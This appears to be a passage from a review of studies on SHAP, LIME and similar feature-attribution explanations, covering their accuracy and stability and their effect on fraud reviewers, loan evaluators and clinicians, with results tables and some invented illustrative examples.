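When two lists disagree, researchers can test which is more accurate by creating data in which the importance of every feature is known. Alonso and Carbó (2022), at Spain's central bank, did this in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*. They generated artificial loan applications, trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict default, and compared the true ranking of features with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. SHAP was generally closer to the true ranking, especially for boosted trees, but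 accuracy could vary a lot with the dataset and the model.

The artificial features were only weakly correlated, as Alonso and Carbó acknowledge, so the test left out strongly correlated features, for which attributions are least reliable. It also compared the explanation with the data rather than directly with the model. If a model had failed to learn that income mattered, a faithful explanation would give income little weight and score poorly as a result. Alonso and Carbó reduced this problem by making sure the models predicted well.

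In the same year, the US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness*, which compared commercial explanation tools from seven technology companies with open-source methods on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably picked out features that mattered to a refusal, but none was best at everything, and the results depended on how people set the tools up. FinRegLab updated the study in 2023 and followed it with policy analysis. The findings are now too old to be much of a guide to a particular vendor's current product, but the advice to test each tool on the lender's own model still holds.

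### Rare fraud

Fraud models learn from very few positive cases, which could make their explanations less stable. Caraker and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing two groups of five correlated features, which gave 20 pairs within the groups. They trained 30 models for each ratio of positive to negative cases.

| Positive to negative cases | Unstable pairs, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7 |
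| 1 to 3 | 19 |
| 1 to 5 | 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 20 |
| 1 to 20 | 20 |

Real card fraud is much rarer than 1 in 20. Caraker and colleagues go too far in concluding that instability is essentially universal in fraud detection. The effect probably arises because more models fit the data equally well when there are few positive cases, and a large card processor may have many thousands of confirmed frauds to learn from even if its fraud rate is tiny. The artificial features were also interchangeable by design, while those in a real fraud model may differ as clearly in importance as age and credit history did in the Lending Club data.

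*Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* (De Lima and Pisani, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME on card fraud, but checks their explanations against a different model from the ones being explained. It uses three datasets: 284,807 real European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent; about 500,000 payments with 3.5% fraud; and 480,000 artificial payments with 0.12% fraud. De Lima and Pisani trained five types of model on each dataset, then picked 25 fraudulent payments from each. For each payment, they took the ten features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest and counted how many were also among the ten with the largest weights in a separate logistic regression.

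SHAP matched the logistic regression more often than LIME did in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. De Lima and Pisani conclude that SHAP performed better overall, but some scores were close to or below what chance would produce. The third dataset has only 12 features, so ten features picked at random would match 83% of the regression's list on average. SHAP scored between 84% and 87%, and LIME 81% or 82%. The second dataset has 19 features, for which chance gives about 53%, but the decision tree's explanations scored 39% with SHAP and 45% with LIME.

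Those low scores do not show that the explanations were wrong. A decision tree may use quite different features from a logistic regression, so an accurate explanation of the tree could score badly. Even for logistic regression, SHAP matched only 74% of the list in the first dataset, which has 30 features. This is unsurprising, because a feature with a large weight contributes almost nothing when its value for a given payment is close to the average. The study therefore measures how closely explanations resemble a logistic regression and offers little evidence about which method is more faithful.

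De Lima and Pisani also balanced the training data by generating fraud records that resemble the real ones, and SHAP used the balanced data as its reference. If half of the reference payments were fraudulent, as is usual with this technique, SHAP compared each payment with a population that is half fraud, but a fraud reviewer would naturally assume the comparison was with ordinary customers. A fraud team that balances its training data should give SHAP a separate reference sample with the real fraud rate.

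### Clinical models

Researchers have done much less of this testing on the models hospitals use for alerts. The nearest result from Caraker and colleagues is a survey of nine datasets they describe as related to healthcare, six of which contained at least one unstable pair of features. But one of the nine is about software defects and another about whether chemicals biodegrade. The rest cover breast cancer, diabetes (twice), heart disease, liver disease, Parkinson's disease and hepatitis. None concerns sepsis or deterioration on a ward, where the model works from repeated measurements of the same patient.

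The researchers also tested the effect of missing values. In artificial data with two groups of strongly correlated features, 12 of 20 pairs were unstable when the data were complete, and all 20 were unstable after the researchers deleted 10% of the values at random. A ward model would often have incomplete laboratory results too, because staff order tests only for some patients. The experiment is a reason to test such a model's explanations, but the result could be quite different for a clinical model trained on hundreds of thousands of patients.

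In *An Empirical Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Clinical Data* (2022), Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models that predict how patients recover from traumatic brain injury. SHAP was the most stable and the most faithful by their measures, but not the easiest to understand. This supports using SHAP for those models, but a hospital could not assume the same ranking for a sepsis alert, particularly since different tests of faithfulness can disagree.

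Clinicians might find it more useful to test whether an explanation reveals that a model has learned something dangerous. The best-known example dates from the 1990s, when researchers in the United States built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who used the model to send them home would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk.

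A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but could not find out what else the network had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small number of interactions, so a doctor can inspect every term. It had learned the same pattern for asthma, and similar ones for chest pain and a history of heart disease. Because the terms were separate, an expert could remove or correct the asthma term without rebuilding the model.

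In both cases people found the problem by reading the model itself. A SHAP list might also have shown asthma lowering a patient's predicted risk, and an alert clinician would probably have questioned it. But a model could pick up much of the same pattern from wheezing or earlier prescriptions, so asthma might not appear among the top three factors on the screen. The clinician would also have to know how the hospital treated these patients.

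Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested detection more directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models, including some that read hand X-rays, to rely on artificial clues they had added to the training images. The explanations were little help to someone who did not already know which clue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some attribution methods also pointed to a clue when the model did not rely on it. These results may be too pessimistic for ward models, because a list of vital signs is easier to read than a highlighted X-ray. But the researchers in the pneumonia case faced the same difficulty, since they worried most about the patterns they had not thought to look for.

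Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model's builder can also deliberately make its attributions hide the real reasons for its scores.

### From a changed reason to a worse decision

None of these tests can show whether an analyst or an applicant made a worse decision. In the comparison of reference groups, the lender refused the same people whichever group it used, so any harm would have to come from what someone then did with the list of reasons. Counting changes in the top reason is a poor measure of that harm because it treats every change as equal. An applicant who reads "bonus" where another model would have given "salary" will probably do nothing differently. But an applicant whose letter names card utilisation instead of a wrongly recorded missed payment could miss the chance to correct the record.

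A fraud reviewer may see two very different lists for the same payment and approve it both times because the billing and shipping addresses match. A perfectly stable list could pass a stability test and still lead reviewers to block honest customers. To learn whether the lists help or harm, researchers have to give them to people who make these decisions and compare their decisions with the actual outcomes.

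## Experiments with fraud reviewers and lending staff

The three fraud reviewers at the large online retailer took part in two experiments with the same deployed model. Jesus and colleagues found that the model's score made the reviewers faster but less accurate, and that attributions seemed to restore part of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues then changed how they sampled payments, what the reviewers could do with each payment and how they counted mistakes. They found no evidence that the attributions helped, and the score saved time without reducing the retailer's losses from wrong decisions.

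### When half the payments were fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues chose 1,300 past payments from the band that the retailer sends to reviewers, making sure that half were fraudulent. The reviewers approved or declined each one. They judged the first 200 payments from the transaction data alone, and the next 200 with the model's score as well. For the last 900, they also saw an attribution from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 payments for each method.

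| Display | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Adding the score saved about 15 seconds per payment and lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, to about what the reviewers would have achieved by approving every payment. Both differences were statistically significant at the 10% level, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large less than 10% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used this threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%.

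With attributions, accuracy was between 5 and 9 points higher than with the score alone. In the 2024 version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, because it was designed to detect differences of about 15 points, with 300 payments per method. For SHAP, a rough 90% interval for the gain over the score alone runs from 1 to 16 points, before correcting for the testing of three methods.

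The reviewers had about one in eight payments in common, which let the researchers measure how often they agreed. They agreed most often when they used LIME, on 85% of comparisons, against 77% with the data alone and 63% with the score alone. This is weak evidence for LIME because the shared sets were small and LIME listed one particular feature for 90% of all payments, so the reviewers may have focused on the same feature each time. They also rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide quickly.

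### What a mistake costs

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, but a fraud team has good reason to weight them differently. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alerts and 100 of the flagged payments are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the retailer $200, and a wrongly declined sale costs it $20.

| Invented policy | Missed frauds | Good sales declined | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 90 | 89.0% | $5,800 |
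| Team B | 25 | 80 | 89.5% | $6,600 |
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | $20,000 |

Team B makes five fewer mistakes than Team A but costs the retailer $800 more. Approving everything is the most accurate of the three policies and by far the most expensive. Team B would be cheaper than Team A only if a missed fraud cost less than twice as much as a declined sale.

Amarasinghe and colleagues built a measure of this kind, which they call percent dollar regret. It is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues explain the weights in the longer version of their paper. When an honest customer makes a $100 payment, the retailer earns the $100 and can expect another $300 from the same customer in later years. If a reviewer declines the payment, there is an even chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later business,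 for an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment counts as a loss of $300. This covers the immediate loss and the longer-term risk of attracting more fraud or a penalty from the card processor. Blocking a fraud neither gains nor loses anything. The measure is therefore

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,D+3\,M}{4\,H}$$

where *D* is the total value of honest payments declined, *M* is the total value of fraudulent payments approved, and *H* is the total value of all honest payments.

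Some of these weights are guesses. Customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, according to the retailer's records, which gives some support to the estimate of future business. But the researchers could not tell from the records how often declined customers paid another way, so they assumed half did. They chose the weight for missed fraud by talking to the reviewers after the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied the weights, but another retailer would need to set its own.

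### The redesigned experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the fraud rate in their sample at about 15%, the true rate in the review band. Reviewers who expect that rate will approve many doubtful payments, and a sample in which half the payments are fraudulent makes this habit look worse than it is.

In the redesigned experiment, reviewers could also escalate a payment, as they can at work, and every escalated payment counted as correctly decided. Jesus and colleagues had made reviewers guess on the payments they would normally escalate.

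Each display now covered 500 payments that the reviewers had not seen before, and two new displays acted as placebos. One listed features picked at random from the model, and the other listed true but useless facts, such as the last digit of the card number. If reviewers did as well with these as with SHAP, the content of the SHAP list was unlikely to be what helped them. The researchers also asked the same questions about confidence after every display, whereas Jesus and colleagues had asked only about the attributions. They interviewed all three reviewers at the end.

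| Display | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Regret | Escalated | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
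| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points, a statistically significant gain, but hardly changed the regret. The reviewers caught the same share of frauds as before and declined fewer honest customers, but declining an honest customer loses less money than approving a fraud. The two measures differed even more clearly for LIME, which had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest regret. All seven accuracy figures are below the 85% or so that the reviewers would have scored by approving everything. The reviewers' regret was lower than that policy's, which would have been about 13% of possible revenue if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value.

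The score saved 28 seconds per payment, mostly because reviewers escalated fewer payments. Each escalation was counted as 600 extra seconds, so the drop in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. A team that spends less time on each escalated payment would save less.

None of the three attribution methods significantly changed accuracy, regret or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14, both significant increases. Regret was about the same with the placebos as with the real attributions.

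The reviewers nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the information on the placebo screens far lower, but their decisions were no worse. They would probably have recommended LIME to a fraud manager choosing which display to buy, although it had the highest regret. In the 2021 experiment the same three people had liked LIME least. Their ratings rose during the later experiment, so they may reflect growing familiarity with the task as much as the quality of the lists.

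In the interviews, the reviewers asked for more context, such as how the listed features compared with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the attribution to make the relevant details more prominent. The existing list gave them more to read about data they could already see.

### Why the conclusions differ

The artificial fraud rate in the 2021 experiment explains part of the disagreement. If the reviewers had made each type of error at the same rate, but with 15% fraud instead of 50%, they would have been right 77.0% of the time with the data alone, 72.1% with the score, and between 78.1% and 80.5% with an attribution. Jesus and colleagues' main result, that reviewers decide best from the data alone, therefore depends on the artificial rate. With the later cost weights and payments of equal value, the regret would be 11.6% with the data alone, 11.7% with LIME and 11.5% with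 SHAP, differences too small to act on.

The same arithmetic does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. The option to escalate may have mattered, because reviewers who could no longer send a doubtful payment to someone else might have relied on a mid-range score even though it was uninformative. The difference may also be due to chance, since the 2021 drop only just met the looser standard of significance.

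Practice could have contributed to the later gain, because everyone saw the data first, then the score, then the attributions. With only three reviewers, neither team could give different displays to different groups. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that practice also affected their comparison between SHAP and the random features. Reviewers saw SHAP first among the attributions and the random features last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the list. The slowdown with SHAP might therefore shrink after a few weeks of use.

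### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is no effect. For accuracy, though, the redesigned experiment makes a large gain from adding SHAP to the score unlikely for these reviewers, since a rough 90% interval for the effect runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4 points.

The regret figures are much less precise, because a few expensive payments can move them and each display covered only about 75 frauds. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals of 6.8% to 11.2% for regret with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. SHAP could therefore have lowered regret by up to about 2.4 percentage points or raised it by up to about 3.4. The reviewers were losing about 9% of possible revenue, so those changes would cut their losses by about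 a quarter or increase them by more than a third. The reviewers caught 38% of frauds with SHAP and 49% without it, but this difference of about eight payments is too small to show whether attributions made them miss more fraud.

These intervals are based on three reviewers at one retailer, so adding more payments would not show how a fourth reviewer would behave. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited every available reviewer and checked that differences in speed between the three did not produce the results on decision time. Unlike at work, the reviewers received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when a list was worth reading. They also saw only payments on which the model was unsure. Attributions might be clearer for payments with very high scores, but reviewers would not see those at a retailer that rejects them automatically.

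### Simulated reviewers

To test whether the attributions contained anything a reviewer could have used, Martin and colleagues replaced the reviewers with random forests, one for each display. They trained each forest on 1,000 payments to predict fraud from what a reviewer would have seen, then tested it on the 500 payments that the real reviewers had judged with that display.

| Display | Regret of simulated reviewer | Regret of real reviewers | Regret of the retailer's model alone |
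|---|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% |

The simulated reviewers did not do significantly better with any attribution than without one. This agrees with the experiment on people, though the intervals again overlap widely. The retailer's model did not change, so its regret, in the right-hand column, varies only because each display came with a different batch of payments. The LIME batch was the hardest for the model, which may partly explain LIME's poor result with the real reviewers.

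The simulation is limited because a random forest reads all the features every time, while a reviewer with only a minute does not. An attribution that added no information could still help a person find the right detail sooner. The simulated reviewers were also no better than the retailer's own score at predicting which payments a real reviewer would decline. Martin and colleagues see the method as a low-effort way to choose which explanations to test on people, which seems a fair use.

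They used it to try a display that showed the score and the six listed features but no other transaction data. Nobody had tested this display on reviewers. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter, rising from 7.1% to 7.2%, but it rose from 8.1% to 9.7% with SHAP and from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. With TreeInterpreter, a shorter screen might save time with little increase in regret. In interviews, however, the reviewers said they treat all features as similarly important when a payment looks legitimate, so they might not be comfortable approving one based on only six features.

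### A null result from students

An earlier study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), shows how researchers can test directly for the absence of a useful effect. The researchers were interested in fraud detection, and van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the 159 participants were mainly students and their tasks did not involve fraud.

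In an experiment by Weerts and colleagues, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to classify particular people as earning over $50,000 a year. They answered once with the model's confidence score and again after seeing a SHAP explanation. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the explanation and 61% after. The researchers then used an equivalence test to rule out any difference larger than 5 percentage points, a margin they had set. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, but the test treated 978 pairs of answers as independent even though they came from only 102 people. Students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

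In another experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school mathematics grades from 13 features, and saw each case either with SHAP or without it. The researchers again found no significant effect, but the 95% interval was so wide that SHAP could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. Only the null result from the undergraduates is evidence that SHAP made little difference.

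The lists changed what people paid attention to, evidently without improving their answers. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants who had no explanation mentioned school absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that SHAP gave absences a large contribution.

### Feedback from money-laundering reviewers

Evidence from anti-money-laundering teams is more limited. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Its reviewers first received the risk score with a SHAP chart of ten values. They found the chart slow to read, partly because they had to know what each feature's technical name meant. The developers then added short summaries written by a language model, which described a ratio of seven-day to 180-day credits, for example, as a sudden rise in incoming money. Reviewers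 said they could then form a first view of an alert more quickly.

This is feedback from users, without a comparison group or a count of correct decisions. It supports translating feature names into ordinary language, as Jesus and colleagues had already done for their reviewers. It doesn't show that the summaries led to better decisions. That should be measured separately, because the fraud reviewers grew more confident in lists that did not help them. Readers can also miss a mistake in a fluent summary that they would have been able to see in a bar chart.

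### Loan evaluators

In lending, researchers have run experiments inside companies and tracked how the loans performed. The model alone is often hard to beat. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) randomly compared algorithmic with human underwriting of car loans, and the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit with a 6.8% lower default rate. The study did not test explanations, but its result means that a lender should compare a reviewer who has an attribution with the model alone, as well as with the reviewer's performance without the attribution.

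In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations, so evaluators improved on the algorithm alone even when they could not see its rationale.

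Seeing the algorithm's rationale did seem to help evaluators choose when to disagree with it. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators who saw the rationale overrode the algorithm about as often as before, but were more likely to do so when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another. Those overrides tended to improve the decision. As a result, evaluators rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. However, too much disagreement made decisions worse.

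This is probably the best evidence that an odd explanation can be a useful warning. Freiesleben and colleagues' proofs do not establish whether a prediction with an odd explanation is more likely to be wrong, but for these evaluators it apparently was. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so all of the gain came from a few cases. The rationale consisted of key explanatory signals, and a lender could not assume that a SHAP list would expose the same contradictions.

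In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found that human evaluators improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both an explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant. The default rate was then significantly lower than with the machine alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. Evaluators who had only one of the two added nothing. The researchers found that evaluators with both connected newly prominent features with others they had overlooked, and so caught some of the machine's errors. They also report that predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the lower default rate did not come only from refusing more people.

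Explanations may have helped here and not at the retailer because the loan evaluators had facts that the model used badly, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model and its reviewers were picking up the same signals. Time may also matter, since comparing a list with a long file takes longer than a minute. No one has tested either idea directly. The studies also made different comparisons, as the loan researchers compared people using the model against the model alone, while the fraud researchers compared reviewers who had attributions with reviewers who had only the score.

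Lenders also employ enough people for researchers to randomise staff as well as cases. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment with 428 lenders that used a machine-generated credit score, to study how much discretion the lenders should have over it. Researchers could use the same design to test attributions on far more than three people.

### Lay people in lending experiments

Other lending experiments use members of the public, who are easier to recruit in large numbers, but this makes it harder to draw conclusions about professionals. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 adults from an online panel imagined themselves as credit applicants. Each judged five credit decisions and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging them. Some saw all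 the data available to the algorithm, some saw which features mattered, and others saw a combination, with or without the exact decision rule.

On average, people judged best when they saw only the data. Seeing only the data helped them notice that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at spotting an incorrect entry, perhaps because there was more to read. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged worse on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and forgot to ask whether the rule made sense. A credit reviewer could easily do the same with a list of contributions, although the experiment did not test such a list.

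In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, they too came from an online panel. When an explanation revealed that the model had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the model's prediction and avoided the explanation. They avoided it less when Chan presented it as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests that they were avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than explanations in general.

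In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Professional loan officers might behave differently, since they answer to a compliance department and see many more cases. Still, a lender that ties staff pay to loan repayment and makes explanations optional should check how often staff open them.

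## Experiments with clinicians

Researchers in the fraud experiments could count reviewers' mistakes because the retailer knew which payments were fraudulent. Researchers who work with clinicians often have no such record, and many measure whether an explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow a model. Others measure accuracy, but mostly with models that analyze scans, where the explanation highlights part of the image. Only a few experiments have tested how a list showing what each item in a patient's record contributed to the model's output affects the accuracy of clinical decisions.

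### Blood orders before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three ways of presenting advice to 63 surgeons and physicians, all of whom had prescribed blood products before operations. The clinicians read a patient description and made a decision, then saw a system's recommendation and decided again. One display gave only the recommendation, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added the chart and a written clinical interpretation. Each display came with six patient descriptions. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one display.

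They measured how far the clinicians moved towards the recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{initial decision}}{\text{recommendation}-\text{initial decision}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and then orders four, the weight of advice is 0.5. A surgeon who ignores the recommendation scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1.

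The average was about 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with the SHAP chart and 0.73 with both the chart and the written interpretation. Trust and satisfaction also rose, and scores on a standard usability questionnaire went from 60 out of 100 to 69 and then 73. The effect varied by department: emergency staff went from 0.43 to 0.69 and 0.83, while surgical staff went from 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.58, a change small enough to be due to chance. Because the third display kept the SHAP chart, the study can't show whether the written interpretation would have worked as well without it.

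The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, so it does not show whether the clinicians made better decisions the second time or were more likely to reject a bad recommendation.

### Acceptance and appropriate reliance

Clinicians rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is better than their own judgement and ignore it when it is worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) based a measure on this definition in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. They call following a worse model over-reliance and ignoring a better one under-reliance. A higher weight of advice could mean less under-reliance, more over-reliance or both.

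Suppose that a clinician and a model disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time.

| Invented display | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions if the model is right about 70 patients | Correct decisions if the model is right about 30 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70% | 70% | 58 | 42 |
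| Informative explanation | 70% | 30% | 70 | 70 |

The persuasive explanation helps when the model is usually right and does equal harm when the model is usually wrong. With the better model, the clinician follows the advice for 70 patients after a persuasive explanation and for 58 after an informative one. Researchers who measured only acceptance would therefore recommend the persuasive display, even though it leads to 12 more mistakes than the informative one.

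*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a similar pattern among 46 physicians who took advice from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time when the advice came with a supporting citation, and 34% of the time when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer 35% of the time with a citation, and 92% without one. Advice with citations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a citation is not a feature attribution. Still, the pattern is close to the persuasive row of the table, and an average acceptance rate would not have shown it.

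### Attributions from patient records

An experiment in intensive care found that doctors were no more influenced by an AI system's recommendation when it came with a feature list. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Each doctor handled 16 cases, some without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the AI recommendation, and some with that recommendation and a list of the most important features.

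The recommendation alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose for the same patients without advice. With the feature list, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the list. Nagendran and colleagues could not say which doses were better, because nobody knows the best dose for such a patient.

It isn't clear why SHAP seemed to increase acceptance of the blood recommendations when this list had no effect. Some of the intensive care doctors said that the listed features made no physiological sense, so they may have found the list unconvincing. The blood study also asked each clinician to decide before and after seeing the advice, which makes a small change easier to detect.

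In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) scored clinicians' insulin doses against reference doses. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each of 40 hospital records. Eight other clinicians then chose doses for the same patients, first alone, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The explanation used an extension of the Shapley value that lists the interaction between two features as a separate contribution instead of splitting it between them.

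The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units of insulin when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The fall from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the step from 1.01 to 0.89 was not. Clinicians with one to three years of experience improved significantly, while senior clinicians hardly changed. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so practice may account for part of the gain. He and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes need explanations to be useful. Their results are compatible with a real benefit from explanations but do not rule out chance.

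In two other experiments accuracy improved, but neither shows that the explanation was the cause. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether lung cancer patients would achieve disease control. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation together. They never saw the prediction by itself, so the prediction alone could have produced the whole gain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would also have made them more accurate.

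### Scans, similar cases and probabilities

Experiments with medical images are often better at separating the effect of the model's prediction from the effect of the explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when the pixels that mattered most to the model were also highlighted. The gain from adding the highlighting was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

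Nicolson and colleagues used a different type of explanation. Their model estimates fetal age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, and the display showed the similar training images with heatmaps. Nine sonographers and one obstetrics trainee each judged 65 images in three separate rounds. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The explanation's effect was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, a rough 95% interval for it runs from about 7 days better to 4 days worse. Participants relied on the model appropriately 66% of the time without explanations and 69% with them, which was also not a significant difference.

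The average also hid large differences between participants. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though a sample of ten could easily miss such a pattern. If a hospital tested the display on only two or three volunteers, the result could depend heavily on who volunteered.

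Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians progressively more information about breast ultrasound images. The clinicians diagnosed ten images without the model and ten with its answer. Later sets added the probability of each diagnosis, the estimated location of the tumour, and areas of high and low confidence. More information did not always improve trust or diagnosis. All the clinicians saw the displays in this order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison. The experiment is a reason not to assume that more explanation is better, but it is not evidence about SHAP because none of the displays listed feature contributions.

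The next table separates four outcomes that are easy to confuse. It compares advice plus an explanation with advice alone, and the last row concerns images.

| Decision | Explanation added | Trust or confidence | Agreement with the model | Accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood orders | SHAP chart | Trust rose | Weight of advice rose from 0.50 to 0.61 | Not an outcome | Not an outcome |
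| Fluid and vasopressor doses | Feature list | Not compared | No added influence | No known correct dose | 79 and 83 seconds; no significant difference |
| Insulin doses | Contributions of features and pairs | Confidence rose from 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10 | Not an outcome | Error fell from 1.01 to 0.89 units; not significant | Not an outcome |
| Age of a fetus | Similar images and heatmaps | Confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5; no significant change in trust | 70% and 73%; no significant difference | Error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days; not significant | 17 and 20 seconds; no significant difference |

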